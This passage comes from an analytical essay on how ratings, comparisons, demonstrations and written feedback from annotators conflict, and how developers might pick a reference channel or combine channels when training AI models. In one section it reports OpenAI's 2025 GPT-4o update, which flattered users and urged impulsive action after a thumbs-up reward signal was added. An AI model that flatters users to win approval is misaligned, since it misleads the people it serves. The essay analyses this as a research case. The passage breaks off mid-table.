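The correction is also sensitive to errors in the reliabilities. The corrected correlation would be 0.91 if both reliabilities were 0.10 lower and 0.67 if both were 0.10 higher. If memory had inflated them to 0.75 and 0.85, the corrected correlation would be 0.63. A small study can produce a corrected correlation above 1, so the result needs a margin of error that includes the uncertainty in the reliabilities.

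Some comparison forms record only which answer won. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) deals with this by turning each annotator's ratings into comparisons, recording which item scored higher and leaving out ties. Suppose people then repeat 68% of their choices and 82% of the orders implied by their ratings. If slips are equally likely on every pair, this means that they slip 20% of the time when choosing and 10% of the time when rating, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. With no mode effect, the channels agree when neither judgment is a slip or when both are:

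0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

Agreement well below 74% would be evidence of a mode effect. This calculation leaves out ties, so the developer should report them separately. Ties caused most of the disagreement between the two groups of crowdworkers who judged Alpaca's answers.

### What a high correlation can hide

A correlation is unaffected by any difference that is the same for every item. Suppose a model turns the nurses' written critiques into scores, and each score is one point below the nurse's own rating. The correlation would be 1, but a developer who discarded every answer scoring below 3 would discard more answers using the critique scores than using the ratings. *Measurement Effects of Survey Mode on the Equivalence of Attitudinal Rating Scale Questions* (Klausch, Hox and Schouten, 2013) reports shifts of this general kind between surveys with and without an interviewer, where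 the mode mainly moved the answers to several questions by the same amount. Developers should therefore compare average scores as well as correlations.

A high correlation can also hide a bias tied to one feature. Suppose that comparisons follow the rating gaps exactly, apart from a small extra preference for the longer answer:

comparison = rating gap + 0.3 × length gap

If both gaps are measured in standard deviations and are uncorrelated, the two channels correlate at 1/√(1 + 0.3²), or about 0.96. A model trained on the comparisons could still learn to write longer answers than one trained on the ratings.

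A regression can find this bias by estimating how much each feature counts in each channel. The developer lists every pair twice, once for each channel, and measures how far A exceeds B on each feature. With length and emergency warnings as the features, the regression is

log-odds that A is ahead = (w₁ + d₁c) × length gap + (w₂ + d₂c) × warning gap

where c is 0 for ratings and 1 for comparisons. The weights w₁ and w₂ apply to ratings, while d₁ and d₂ are the changes in those weights when people compare. A change in a weight doesn't prove that people's priorities differ, because noisier answers shrink all the weights together. The invented results below show why it helps to look at the ratio.

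| Case | Weight of length | Weight of warning | Length ÷ warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Comparisons with more noise | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Comparisons with different priorities | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits a regression like this to comparisons alone. The regression learned weights for about 12 features of chatbot answers, such as relevance and formatting, and correctly predicted 72.8% of the clear preferences of people whose choices it had not been trained on. Testing for a mode effect would also require the same people's ratings of the same answers.

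A regression can only test the features it includes, and longer answers may also be better in ways nobody measured. Editing the answers gives stronger evidence. A developer could add a warning about black stools to half the copies of answer B, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the warning helps B more in comparisons than in ratings.

The same approach can include demonstrations and language feedback, although neither comes with a score. The nurse could write a reply to the same patient twice, some weeks apart, and the developer could check whether each reply mentions black stools. She could also write her criteria twice. If a model interprets what she wrote, the developer should run it on the same text more than once to separate the model's inconsistency from hers.

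### Several qualities at once

Annotators often rate both helpfulness and harmlessness. If the two ratings rise and fall together, helpful answers may really be less harmful, or annotators may be giving the same general score twice. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, showed how to tell these explanations apart by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods. In annotation, the traits are the qualities being judged and the methods are the channels. The correlations below are invented, and the figures in brackets are retest reliabilities.

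| | Rating: helpful | Rating: harmless | Comparison: helpful | Comparison: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: helpful | (0.60) | | | |
| Rating: harmless | 0.40 | (0.65) | | |
| Comparison: helpful | 0.50 | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| Comparison: harmless | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.70) |

Campbell and Fiske look first at the correlations for the same quality in different channels, here 0.50 and 0.45. These should be well above zero, higher than the correlations between different qualities in different channels (0.10), and ideally higher than those between different qualities in the same channel (0.40 and 0.30). The invented data pass all three tests. A fourth test is whether the qualities relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the table, but it is of little use with fewer than three qualities.

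When helpfulness and harmlessness correlate more strongly within a channel than across channels, the difference shows the channel's contribution. Ratings of the two qualities correlate at 0.40, but a rating of one and a comparison on the other correlate at 0.10. If ratings and comparisons are similarly reliable, most of the 0.40 comes from using ratings for both qualities.

Real data can look much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint results from a 1934 study that measured schoolchildren's character with classmates' ratings and a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with the test of courtesy. The test was very unreliable (reliability 0.28), but correcting for measurement error raises that correlation only to about 0.27. The classmates seem mostly to have reported how much they liked each other.

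*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) suggests using the same kind of table for AI-written text, with traits such as coherence and fluency. It warns that these methods can show how many underlying qualities the scores capture, if any, but not whether those qualities are the intended ones.

### Does "helpful" mean the same thing in both channels?

A measure has the property called measurement invariance if it works in the same way for different groups of people or under different conditions. For two channels that both produce scores, one can write

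score = a + b × quality + error

Invariance requires both channels to measure the same quality with the same a and b. A different a shifts every score, and a different b stretches or squeezes the scale. If the channels measure different qualities, adjusting a and b won't make the scores comparable. For example, the nurse might take "helpful" to mean kind when she rates B alone, but useful in an emergency when she compares B with A.

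Retest reliability can't detect this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues explain that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give very consistent answers about the wrong thing. They recommend asking annotators how they interpret the criteria, and checking statistically whether an item works differently for different groups. The regression by channel is a similar check. If an emergency warning counts towards helpfulness only in comparisons, the nurse may well have interpreted "helpful" differently when rating, but may also have overlooked the warning.

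### The analysis applied to language models

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) did this kind of analysis on a large scale in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, using language models as the annotators. Seven models labelled the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under 12 task designs. The designs varied whether the model gave the two labels separately or together (and, if together, which came first), whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. Each model labelled every tweet three times under each design, so the researchers could separate the effect of the design from ordinary inconsistency.

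The median agreement was 0.91 between repeats of the same design and 0.76 between different designs. The table gives the mean for each model.

| Model | Same design repeated | Different designs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 |
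| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 |

The first column is Fleiss' kappa for three individual runs, and the second is Cohen's kappa for the most common label in each set of three. Taking the most common label removes some noise, so the drop would probably be larger if both columns compared individual runs. Noise can't explain much of the drop. If we treat kappa roughly as a correlation and assume that the most common labels were no more reliable than single runs, correcting for noise gives 0.76 / 0.91, or about 0.84. Llama 4 was the most consistent model under a fixed design, but changing the design affected it more than it affected GPT-5.4.

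In regressions, showing six tweets at a time lowered the share marked as offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. Asking for confidence raised it by 2.3 points, so a request meant to measure the models' uncertainty changed their labels. But effects differed between models. Showing six tweets at a time raised the share marked as hate speech for three models and lowered it for four. A study of people should likewise estimate the effect for each annotator, since opposite effects could cancel out in the average.

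Reiter and colleagues also calculated how much these choices add to the uncertainty about the share of offensive tweets. With 3,000 tweets, sampling alone gives a margin of error of 1.5 percentage points. Run-to-run variation raises it only to 1.6, but the choice of design raises it to 11.1 and the choice of model to 12.8. Labelling more tweets under one design would not reveal this extra uncertainty.

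For a human benchmark, they used the labels that Kern and colleagues had collected for the same tweets in five screen layouts, none of which asked for confidence. Across those layouts, the standard deviation was 3.3 points for the share of tweets marked as offensive and 2.7 points for the share marked as hate speech. Across the six model designs that also didn't ask for confidence, the standard deviations were 4.6 and 5.1 points, or 1.4 and 1.9 times as large. The paper's abstract compares the human figures with all 12 model designs, which makes the gap look wider.

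Even the narrower comparison is inexact, because the human layouts differed from the model designs and different people worked in each layout. An effect can also differ in direction between people and models. Asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the share that the models marked as offensive by 2.7 points when the question about offensive language came first.

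All 12 designs used the same yes-or-no labels, so the study varied the layout of the task but not the channel. Its annotators were models, and each request started afresh, so a model could not remember its earlier labels or learn from them. People can, so researchers who repeat the analysis with people will need the gap between sessions and the same-channel repeats to deal with memory and learning.

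## Which channel should count as the standard

Suppose a developer finds a mode effect in which nurses favor answer B when they rate and answer A when they compare. Adjusting the ratings to match the comparisons would teach the model to warn about black stools, while adjusting the comparisons to match the ratings would teach it to be warm. The size of the gap doesn't show which adjustment to make, so the developer needs another reason to choose a reference channel, the one whose judgments the others should match.

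Economists face the same problem with consumers who choose differently in different settings. Behavioural welfare economics is the study of what to count as good for people whose choices conflict, and much of its reasoning also applies to annotation.

### Answers that someone can check

For questions of fact, the developer can prefer the channel that best matches a record or an expert finding. Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau made a similar check when they compared graduates' answers with university records. For example, specialists could list the warning signs that replies to 200 patients should mention, and the developer could check whether the nurses' ratings or their comparisons more often favour the replies that include them.

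Nobody can draw up such a list for kindness or the right length. Later satisfaction could serve as a substitute, but a patient might be very satisfied with answer B until the bleeding starts, and the nurse's satisfaction is a separate measure. The economist Douglas Bernheim argues more generally that measuring well-being directly faces serious conceptual difficulties.

A developer can still use facts to rule out some answers. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes ignoring choices that people make while mistaken about their options. In its example, someone picks one option after hearing both described, but the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the first choice is the better guide. A developer could likewise ask a nurse who has just given B a 4 whether it names any emergency signs. If she says yes, she has misread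 B, which names none, and the developer can drop her rating without having to know how warm a good answer should be.

### Considered judgment

Another view is that the best guide is what people decide with time, information and experience. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How Are Preferences Revealed?*, recommend giving extra weight to people with relevant training and to choices made after long practice. They cite evidence that new credit card holders pay about five times as much in fees as experienced ones, and that each time someone pays a fee, such as a late fee, the chance of paying it again the next month drops by a third. The early fees are evidently mistakes and don't show that people are happy to pay for being late. Annotators seldom get such feedback, so a nurse's ratings may not improve with practice.

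The developer can learn more from this view about working conditions than about channels. To choose a channel, the developer could show the nurse her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. Bernheim and Rangel object that her reply is just another choice in another setting. Someone has to decide that it outranks the first two answers, and asking her to confirm that decision starts an endless regress.

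The objection is sound if the reply is supposed to have a special status. But the nurse may also have learned something new by then, such as that B lacks the warning, and on Bernheim and Rangel's own terms that is a good reason to prefer her later answer. The reason is weaker if she has learned only that she contradicted herself. Reflection can also do harm, as it did when the students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster were less happy with their choice afterwards.

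### What people do and what they say

Economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over statements, on the grounds that actions have consequences that mere statements lack. Beshears and colleagues think this goes too far. They list five situations in which behaviour is a poor guide to people's interests: accepting a default, facing a complex problem, having little experience, being a target of marketing, and weighing benefits and drawbacks that come at different times.

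At four American companies, 25% to 43% of employees had joined the retirement savings plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled everyone who didn't opt out. Going by behaviour alone, one could conclude either that most workers want to save this way or that most don't, depending on the default. Enrolment tends to fall in between when everyone must state a choice by a deadline. Approving an AI agent's request is the annotation task closest to accepting a default, so approvals are a poor candidate for the standard.

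Statements can be unreliable too. At another company, two thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Beshears and colleagues don't take such statements at face value, but they think it would be strange to work out what people want without considering their own views.

It is also unclear which annotation channel counts as behaviour. Picking A over B has no consequences for the nurse, even though it looks like an action. By the economists' traditional standard, all four channels are mostly talk. The replies she sends to her own patients would be better evidence of her behaviour, though they may reflect habit or lack of time.

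Timing can set a written instruction against a rating. Suppose that working through a maths problem costs a student 4 units of effort today and brings 6 units of benefit tomorrow, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. (Beshears and colleagues use these numbers for an investment.) A week ahead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future:

−4/2 + 6/2 = 1

She therefore tells her AI tutor not to give away answers. With the problem in front of her, only the benefit is in the future:

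−4 + 6/2 = −1

Suppose a user tells an AI not to solve problems for her, then gives a thumbs up to a reply that solves one. Some people would trust the instruction because she wrote it when she wasn't tempted. Others would trust the rating, because people may appreciate what something is worth to them only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that the pattern of choices can't settle this kind of dispute.

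### Keeping only what the channels agree on

Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't require choosing one channel as the standard. It counts one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This must hold in every setting the analyst considers relevant, including settings that differ only in a feature such as the order of the options, which may affect the choice but shouldn't matter to someone deciding on the person's behalf. If the channel is treated as such a feature, and each channel gives a consistent order, A is better than B only when A ranks above B in every channel. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never produces a circular order, and that no other rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice.

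The rule may settle very little. Suppose there is a third answer, C, which is kind and thorough and mentions black stools, but rambles. The nurse might order the three answers like this:

| Channel | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | B | A | C |
| Comparison | A | C | B |
| Her written criteria | C | B | A |

Her ratings and comparisons agree on only one of the three pairs, A over C, and her written criteria reverse it, so all three channels agree on no pair. A majority vote produces a cycle, because two channels put B over A, two put A over C, and two put C over B. Bernheim and Rangel also distrust counting because an analyst can always invent more settings of one kind. For example, a developer could give ratings two votes by adding a second rating form. Bernheim and Rangel add that people may decide best in a rare setting.

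The problem can be smaller in real data. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin (2021) applied two such rules, including Bernheim and Rangel's, to standard data from laboratory experiments and everyday life, and the rules usually left little doubt about what to select. An earlier version of the paper reports that Bernheim and Rangel's rule gives no clear guidance for most hypothetical patterns of demand, but does for most of the patterns people actually show. However, these data all come from choices, and moving from a choice to a rating or a demonstration is a bigger change than moving from one choice to another.

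Dsouza and Kovatchev's student data give a rough idea of how many annotation pairs the strict rule could order. The students' own ratings and choices matched on 60% of pairs, so the rule would order at most that share. Bernheim and Rangel also define a weaker version, under which a tie in one channel doesn't cancel a preference in the other. It would order up to 88% of pairs, since only 12% were strict reversals, but it can produce circular orders in some cases.

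The rule still has two problems even when it settles most pairs. Because the rule's "never" is literal, a single careless answer can remove an ordering, and repeating the questions makes this more likely. Agreement across channels also doesn't guarantee a good answer. If length sways nurses in every channel, the rule will preserve that bias.

### If there is no true value to recover

It may be a mistake to ask which channel shows what the nurse really thinks of B if, as Slovic argues, people often construct a preference while answering. Bernheim and Rangel also don't rely on a true value behind people's choices, but their reason is that choices deserve respect because they are choices, whatever produced them.

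One of their cases is "coherent arbitrariness", in which an irrelevant cue changes how much something counts but people choose consistently as long as the cue stays the same. With the channel as the cue, the nurse's judgments might follow

value = safety + d × warmth

where d is 0.5 when she compares and 2 when she rates. Suppose A scores 3 for safety and 1 for warmth, and B scores 1 and 3. A wins by 3.5 to 2.5 in comparisons, and B wins by 7 to 5 in ratings. If the channel creates the weight, neither value of d is a distorted report of a correct one. But an answer that scores 3 on both qualities beats A and B at either weight, so constructed preferences can still support some firm conclusions.

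The developer still has to train a model, and the training data will contain some value of d. Using the cheapest channel would set that value by accident. If nothing about the nurse's mind determines the right weight, the developer needs to consider what her judgments will be used for.

### What the annotator is there to do

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the first, extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers can overrule them at will. In the second, annotators provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. In the third, annotators have the authority to decide what the system should do, as a representative sample of the public.

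The roles call for different ways of running a project. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to "our preferences", and they tended to reject annotator applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. This screening makes sense if annotators are meant to extend the researchers' judgment, but it defeats the purpose if they are meant to have authority, because it removes people for disagreeing.

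Coyne doesn't match the roles to channels, but they suggest the following choices.

| Role | Standard for a good answer | Suitable reference channel |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers' own verdict | Whichever best reproduces that verdict on test items |
| Evidence about a fact | The fact | Language that states the claim and the grounds for it |
| Evidence about a community's views | The range of views people hold | Private ratings of single answers |
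| Authority | A fair decision by representative people | Language for rules, with comparisons for hard cases |

Under extension, a mode effect is an error, and the developer can measure it against the designers' labels. But the designers may have mode effects of their own, so they first need to decide what their verdict is. Comparisons are a weak standard for facts because the winning answer may also be wrong, whereas a written claim about black stools can be looked up. Private ratings of single answers seem best for learning what a community finds offensive, since users normally see one answer at a time and an audience would make raters more tactful. Coyne would keep the share of people who object rather than reduce it to a majority verdict.

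People who have the authority to decide how a system should behave ought to know that their answers will shape it, so this knowledge should not count as contamination. Coyne suggests asking them directly whether the system should be able to produce an output. A developer who then adjusts their answers to match another channel is overruling them. It would be more consistent with their role to show them the conflict between the channels and let them resolve it.

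Annotators' confusion about their role may cause some mode effects. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that such instructions don't specify whether annotators should apply company policy, their own judgment or the community's standards. If a nurse writes demonstrations as a medical expert but makes comparisons by guessing what the company likes, her demonstrations and comparisons will differ because she is doing different jobs. In that case, clearer instructions would help more than a statistical correction.

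Coyne recommends a separate pipeline for each quality, such as the role of evidence for the accuracy of a dose, extension for tone, and authority for whether a model should take a stand on a political controversy. The nurse's judgments might then need one reference channel for medical content and another for warmth. Someone still has to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict. Coyne replies by asking which role should govern that decision, but this risks a regress, as does asking the nurse which of her answers should count.

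### Fairness only when training an AI

A person might accept $3 out of $10 in an ordinary ultimatum game but reject it when told that the choice will train an AI. This person is hypothetical, because the experiments that found the effect assigned different people to the two conditions. Treiman and colleagues regard the shift as a problem for AI that is meant to learn unbiased preferences. The rejection could also better express how people want an AI to act.

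Most of the positions so far don't settle which condition should be the standard. There is no record of the correct split to check against. The choices in both conditions are behaviour, with at most a few cents at stake. Keeping only the responses on which the two conditions agree would discard the low offers, which are the ones in dispute. In the second experiment by Treiman and colleagues, people training an AI also seem to have rejected $4 more often, so some fairly generous offers would be discarded too.

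If the standard is considered judgment, it counts somewhat against the rejection, because the team's later experiments suggest that people act on intuition when training an AI. Wouter Kool, one of the researchers, told WashU that the team hadn't asked about motives and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

The choice of standard is clearer once the developer says what the data are for. If the AI has to predict which offers people accept in ordinary life, the rejection is a distortion. If participants are deciding what offers an AI should make, ordinary play is poor evidence, because someone can take $3 without thinking it fair. The rejection is better evidence, but it is still a vague instruction. The researchers didn't tell participants how the AI would learn, and an AI could use the same rejections to make fair offers or to find the lowest offer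 people will take.

A developer also cannot assume that people show their ideals whenever they train a machine. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), 597 people earned one cent for each point reported on die rolls that only they could see. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When a machine reported for them, about 75% were honest if they had to write a rule for each number, 50% if they picked a dataset to train it, and 15% if they set a dial between accuracy and profit. If training choices always showed more truly what people want, half of those who picked a dataset would want machines that cheat. Köbis and colleagues more plausibly suggest that vague instructions let people profit without telling the machine to lie.

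People who rejected low offers in order to train an AI for others gave up money, while people who picked a dishonest dataset made money. The rejections are therefore more credible evidence of how people think an AI should act, but asking them directly would be better. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) does this by asking people to rate how socially appropriate an offer is when a language model makes it on someone's behalf.

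## Combining channels: models, corrections and their limits

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

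A small calculation shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal takes one point off a flattering reply, and the thumbs add two points. If the thumbs have a share w of the total weight, flattery pays when

2w − (1 − w) > 0

That happens as soon as w passes one third. The numbers are invented, because OpenAI did not give its weights.

The episode is good evidence that the mix of signals matters, but poor evidence of a mode effect. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI reported no test that removed only the thumbs ratings. Those ratings came from users, and OpenAI doesn't say who or what supplied the primary signal, so the two signals may have differed because different people were judging.

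Comparisons might not have caught the problem either. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small group of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and how they used the model. The results seemed positive, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. If that explanation is right, the timing of the judgments mattered more than their form.

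### One model for four channels

A developer who wants to combine channels deliberately needs an observation model for each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, express all of them in one formula by treating feedback as a choice from a set of options:

P(person picks c) = exp(β × value of c) / Σ exp(β × value of c′)

The sum runs over every option c′. The reliability β sets how closely the person's choices follow the values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. To apply the formula to a channel, the developer has to specify the options and how each relates to the AI system's outputs.

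In a comparison the options are simply the two answers. If r(A) is the value of answer A, the formula becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

With β = 2, if A's value is 0.2 higher than B's, A wins about 60% of the time. Adding ten points to both values doesn't change that percentage, so comparisons show only differences in value, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*.

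People rate an output against some standard. Jeon and colleagues cite studies in which people reward or punish a learner according to whether it does better or worse than they expected. Jeon and colleagues therefore treat a thumbs up as a choice of the actual output over the expected one. A user whose expectations have risen may give a thumbs down to a reply she would once have liked.

The expected output works as a threshold, and a five-point scale needs four of them, t₂ to t₅, for each annotator:

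P(score of k or more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − tₖ)))

Suppose an answer is worth 1.0 and β is 2. A nurse whose threshold for a 4 is 0.5 will give it at least a 4 about 73% of the time. A stricter colleague with a threshold of 1.5 will do so about 27% of the time, even though they agree on what the answer is worth. Giving each annotator her own thresholds stops the developer from mistaking strictness for a low opinion of the answer.

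For a demonstration, the options are all the replies the nurse might have written. Nobody can list them all, so the developer has to guess what they are. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to wrong conclusions about what the nurse values.

When the nurse gives language feedback, she chooses among things she could have said. The value of an instruction is the average value of the outputs that comply with it. Jeon and colleagues give the example of telling a robot not to go into the water. A robot that stands still complies, but someone who wanted it to stand still would have said so. So what the nurse left unsaid is also evidence, provided it had occurred to her.

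The developer combines channels by multiplying the probabilities of all the judgments and looking for the values that make the product largest. This assumes the judgments are independent once the values are fixed. If length sways every rating in the same way, a thousand ratings repeat one error, but the formula counts them as a thousand independent pieces of evidence.

### A bias for each channel

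The obvious repair is to let each channel add something of its own:

value in a channel = r + b × length

Here b is the channel's bias towards length, and a fuller model would have similar terms for warmth, warnings and so on. Researchers already use bias terms within a single channel. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) mentions two extensions of the logistic comparison model, Factor-BT and BARP, that allow for systematic biases in people's choices.

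No amount of data can determine b itself. Suppose the developer raises her estimate of the value of length by 0.3 and lowers the bias of every channel by 0.3. The model then predicts exactly the same ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and critiques as before. Only the differences between the channels' biases affect the predictions, so the developer has to choose a reference channel and set its bias to zero.

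To estimate that difference for each person, the developer needs a bridge sample, in which the same people judge the same items in both channels. Randomly assigning different people to each channel would show only the average difference.

The channels also need a common unit, because one may make every difference between answers look larger than the other does. The developer could set this unit by assuming that a particular feature, such as a warning about bleeding, counts equally in both channels. If that assumption is wrong, the correction for length will be wrong too.

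Suppose the nurse's comparisons imply a value of 1.2 for the short answer, A, and 1.0 for the long one, B. Suppose also that her ratings add 0.5 to B for its length, which puts it at 1.5.

| How the developer combines the channels | A (short) | B (long) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pooling, no correction | 1.20 | 1.25 | B |
| Ratings corrected to match comparisons | 1.20 | 1.00 | A |
| Comparisons corrected to match ratings | 1.20 | 1.50 | B |

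Both corrections remove the conflict between the channels, but they produce opposite winners. The 0.5 comes from the bridge sample, but the choice of reference has to depend on what the data are for. Without a correction, the winner depends on how the channels are weighted, and B wins if ratings have more than 40% of the weight. A developer who buys more ratings because they are cheap could therefore change the model's style unintentionally.

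### Reliability does not measure bias

Many systems skip the bias terms and estimate only β, or set it to 1 for every channel. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether it helps to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback. They simulated people who gave demonstrations, compared routes or stopped a robot in a small grid world. They calibrated β using feedback given in pursuit of goals the researchers already knew.

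Fitted reliabilities gave much better results than the default when the simulated people were erratic. Setting the reliability β too high did more harm than setting it too low. With β = 1, the model gives a 27% probability to someone choosing an option that is one point worse than the alternative. With β = 5, the probability is 0.7%, so a learner that sees one such mistake will nearly rule out the person's true values and settle on others that would make the choice sensible.

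Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people systematic biases. Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and with too much attention to intense moments, but not with optimism or pessimism. It often did much worse than using a model of the exact bias. This is expected because β can only stretch or shrink the gaps between options. In the nurse's case, a low β for ratings would reduce their influence and might let A win, but B would still be rated higher.

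The effect of a bias on the estimate of β also depends on the developer's method. If judges consistently favor longer responses, that preference doesn't lower an estimate based on repeated judgments, but a developer who bases the estimate on known right answers will count some of the preference as noise.

In Ghosal and colleagues' test with real people, seven participants made five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five sets of goals. The researchers deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations but made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was particularly large when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request.

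That choice also depends on how reliable people are. In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were most useful at the start, and comparisons were most useful later for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order does not always work best. Demonstrations were more informative when people were reliable, but comparisons were more informative when they were not, because a person who errs has many more ways to give an uninformative demonstration than an uninformative comparison.

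Their calibration is hard to repeat with annotators. The researchers could assign participants a goal and check their answers against it, but nobody can assign the nurse her own opinion of a warm tone. A developer could ask her to judge only medical safety and compare her answers with specialists', but this would measure how well she applies someone else's standard. Liu, Shi and Sun describe newer models in which an annotator's reliability varies with the type of question. These could at least represent the nurse as more consistent on dosage than on tone.

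### Simulated feedback and real people

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of mixed feedback, in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, without human judgments. They simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. They trained a reward model on each kind in ten simulated robot and driving tasks, then averaged the six models' predictions. The average did as well as the best single kind of feedback on one walking task, but on another it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

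These results can't show what happens when channels conflict as human ones do. The researchers made each rating by sorting a clip's true score into one of ten equal bins, and each comparison by subtracting one true score from another. Both came from the same true reward, so they could differ only through rounding and the random noise the researchers added. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback may contain biases and call for studies with people.

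They also tried giving more weight to reward models with less uncertain predictions. With human data, this could favour a biased channel. A steady bias towards length is easy to predict, so a reward model trained on that channel may show low uncertainty and receive extra weight.

*MAVRL* (2026) illustrates why developers still want several channels. In a grid world, demonstrations established the value of squares along the expert's path but left much of the grid uncertain. Ratings identified the goal but gave little information about the squares around it. Comparisons gave information about more of the grid but sometimes overvalued squares on the way to the goal. Combining the feedback closely recovered the true values. Here too, every channel was based on the same set of true values.

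Human ratings are less consistent than simulated ones, even within a channel. For *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated clips of simulated robots. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar true scores, which a simulated rater would not do. Robots trained on these inconsistent ratings still did only slightly worse. But the task had an official score to aim for, unlike a conversation about back pain.

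The most thorough combination of human ratings and comparisons comes from the study of Chinese paintings by Zhao and colleagues, in which the same 15 specialists did both. The researchers used comparisons to put the paintings in order and ratings to attach the order to a five-point scale. They selected as anchors some paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on, and converted each painting's position q into a score:

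score = 1 + 4 / (1 + exp(−(aq + b)))

They chose a and b to fit the anchors. The formula keeps the order of the positions, although the method also moves the anchor paintings slightly towards their ratings in the process.

Zhao and colleagues had some grounds for using comparisons to set the order of the paintings. The specialists agreed with each other more when comparing than when rating, and their comparisons better separated paintings that the experts had sorted into high, medium and low quality by discussion (92% against 86%). The advantage remained when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. Without that check, it could have been explained by the fact that each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per specialist but received only one rating.

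To check the result, they calculated the scores with two ranking methods. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average with the anchors and by 0.28 without them. This suggests that the choice of ranking method matters little. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since both methods used the same comparisons and anchors. The procedure also doesn't estimate a mode effect. If the specialists favour striking colours when they see two paintings together, paintings with such colours will get higher combined scores.

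*Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) develops a method for choosing which judgments to buy when picking the best few items from a large pool. It uses thumbs ratings and comparisons, which may differ in accuracy and cost. The idea is to use ratings early to find promising items cheaply, and comparisons later to order the best ones.

Unlike comparisons, ratings contain information about how good the items are on average. A method that rewards any reduction in uncertainty will therefore collect too many ratings, even though knowing the average doesn't help to decide which items are best. The researchers describe making this mistake themselves.

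Their model assumes that one underlying value drives both channels, and they tested it only in simulation. With real annotators, a mode effect could spread to items that nobody rated. Suppose people have chosen A over B, and someone then gives B a thumbs up partly because it is long. The model raises its estimate of B and, because of the earlier comparison, its estimate of A as well, so A benefits from a bias towards length even if A is short.

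### Corrections from survey research

Survey researchers have worked longest on correcting real answers. Tomova and colleagues review several remedies, and each has a counterpart in annotation.

The simplest correction is to adjust for the mode, for example by including it as a variable in a regression. A developer who finds that critiques, converted to scores, average two points less than ratings could add two points to every critique score. This works if the channel caused the gap. But suppose there is no mode effect, and the gap exists because annotators rate answers they like and write critiques of answers they don't. If the rated answers really average 4 and the criticised ones 2, the correction raises a criticised answer worth 2.5 to 4.5, wrongly placing it above a rated answer worth 3.5.

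Adjustment can also make unrelated variables appear related. Suppose there are 400 answers, half of them long and half accurate, and length is unrelated to accuracy. Annotators write a critique of every answer that is long or inaccurate, and only rate the 100 that are short and accurate.

| Answers | Number | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| All long answers | 200 | 50% |
| All short answers | 200 | 50% |
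| Long answers with a critique | 200 | 50% |
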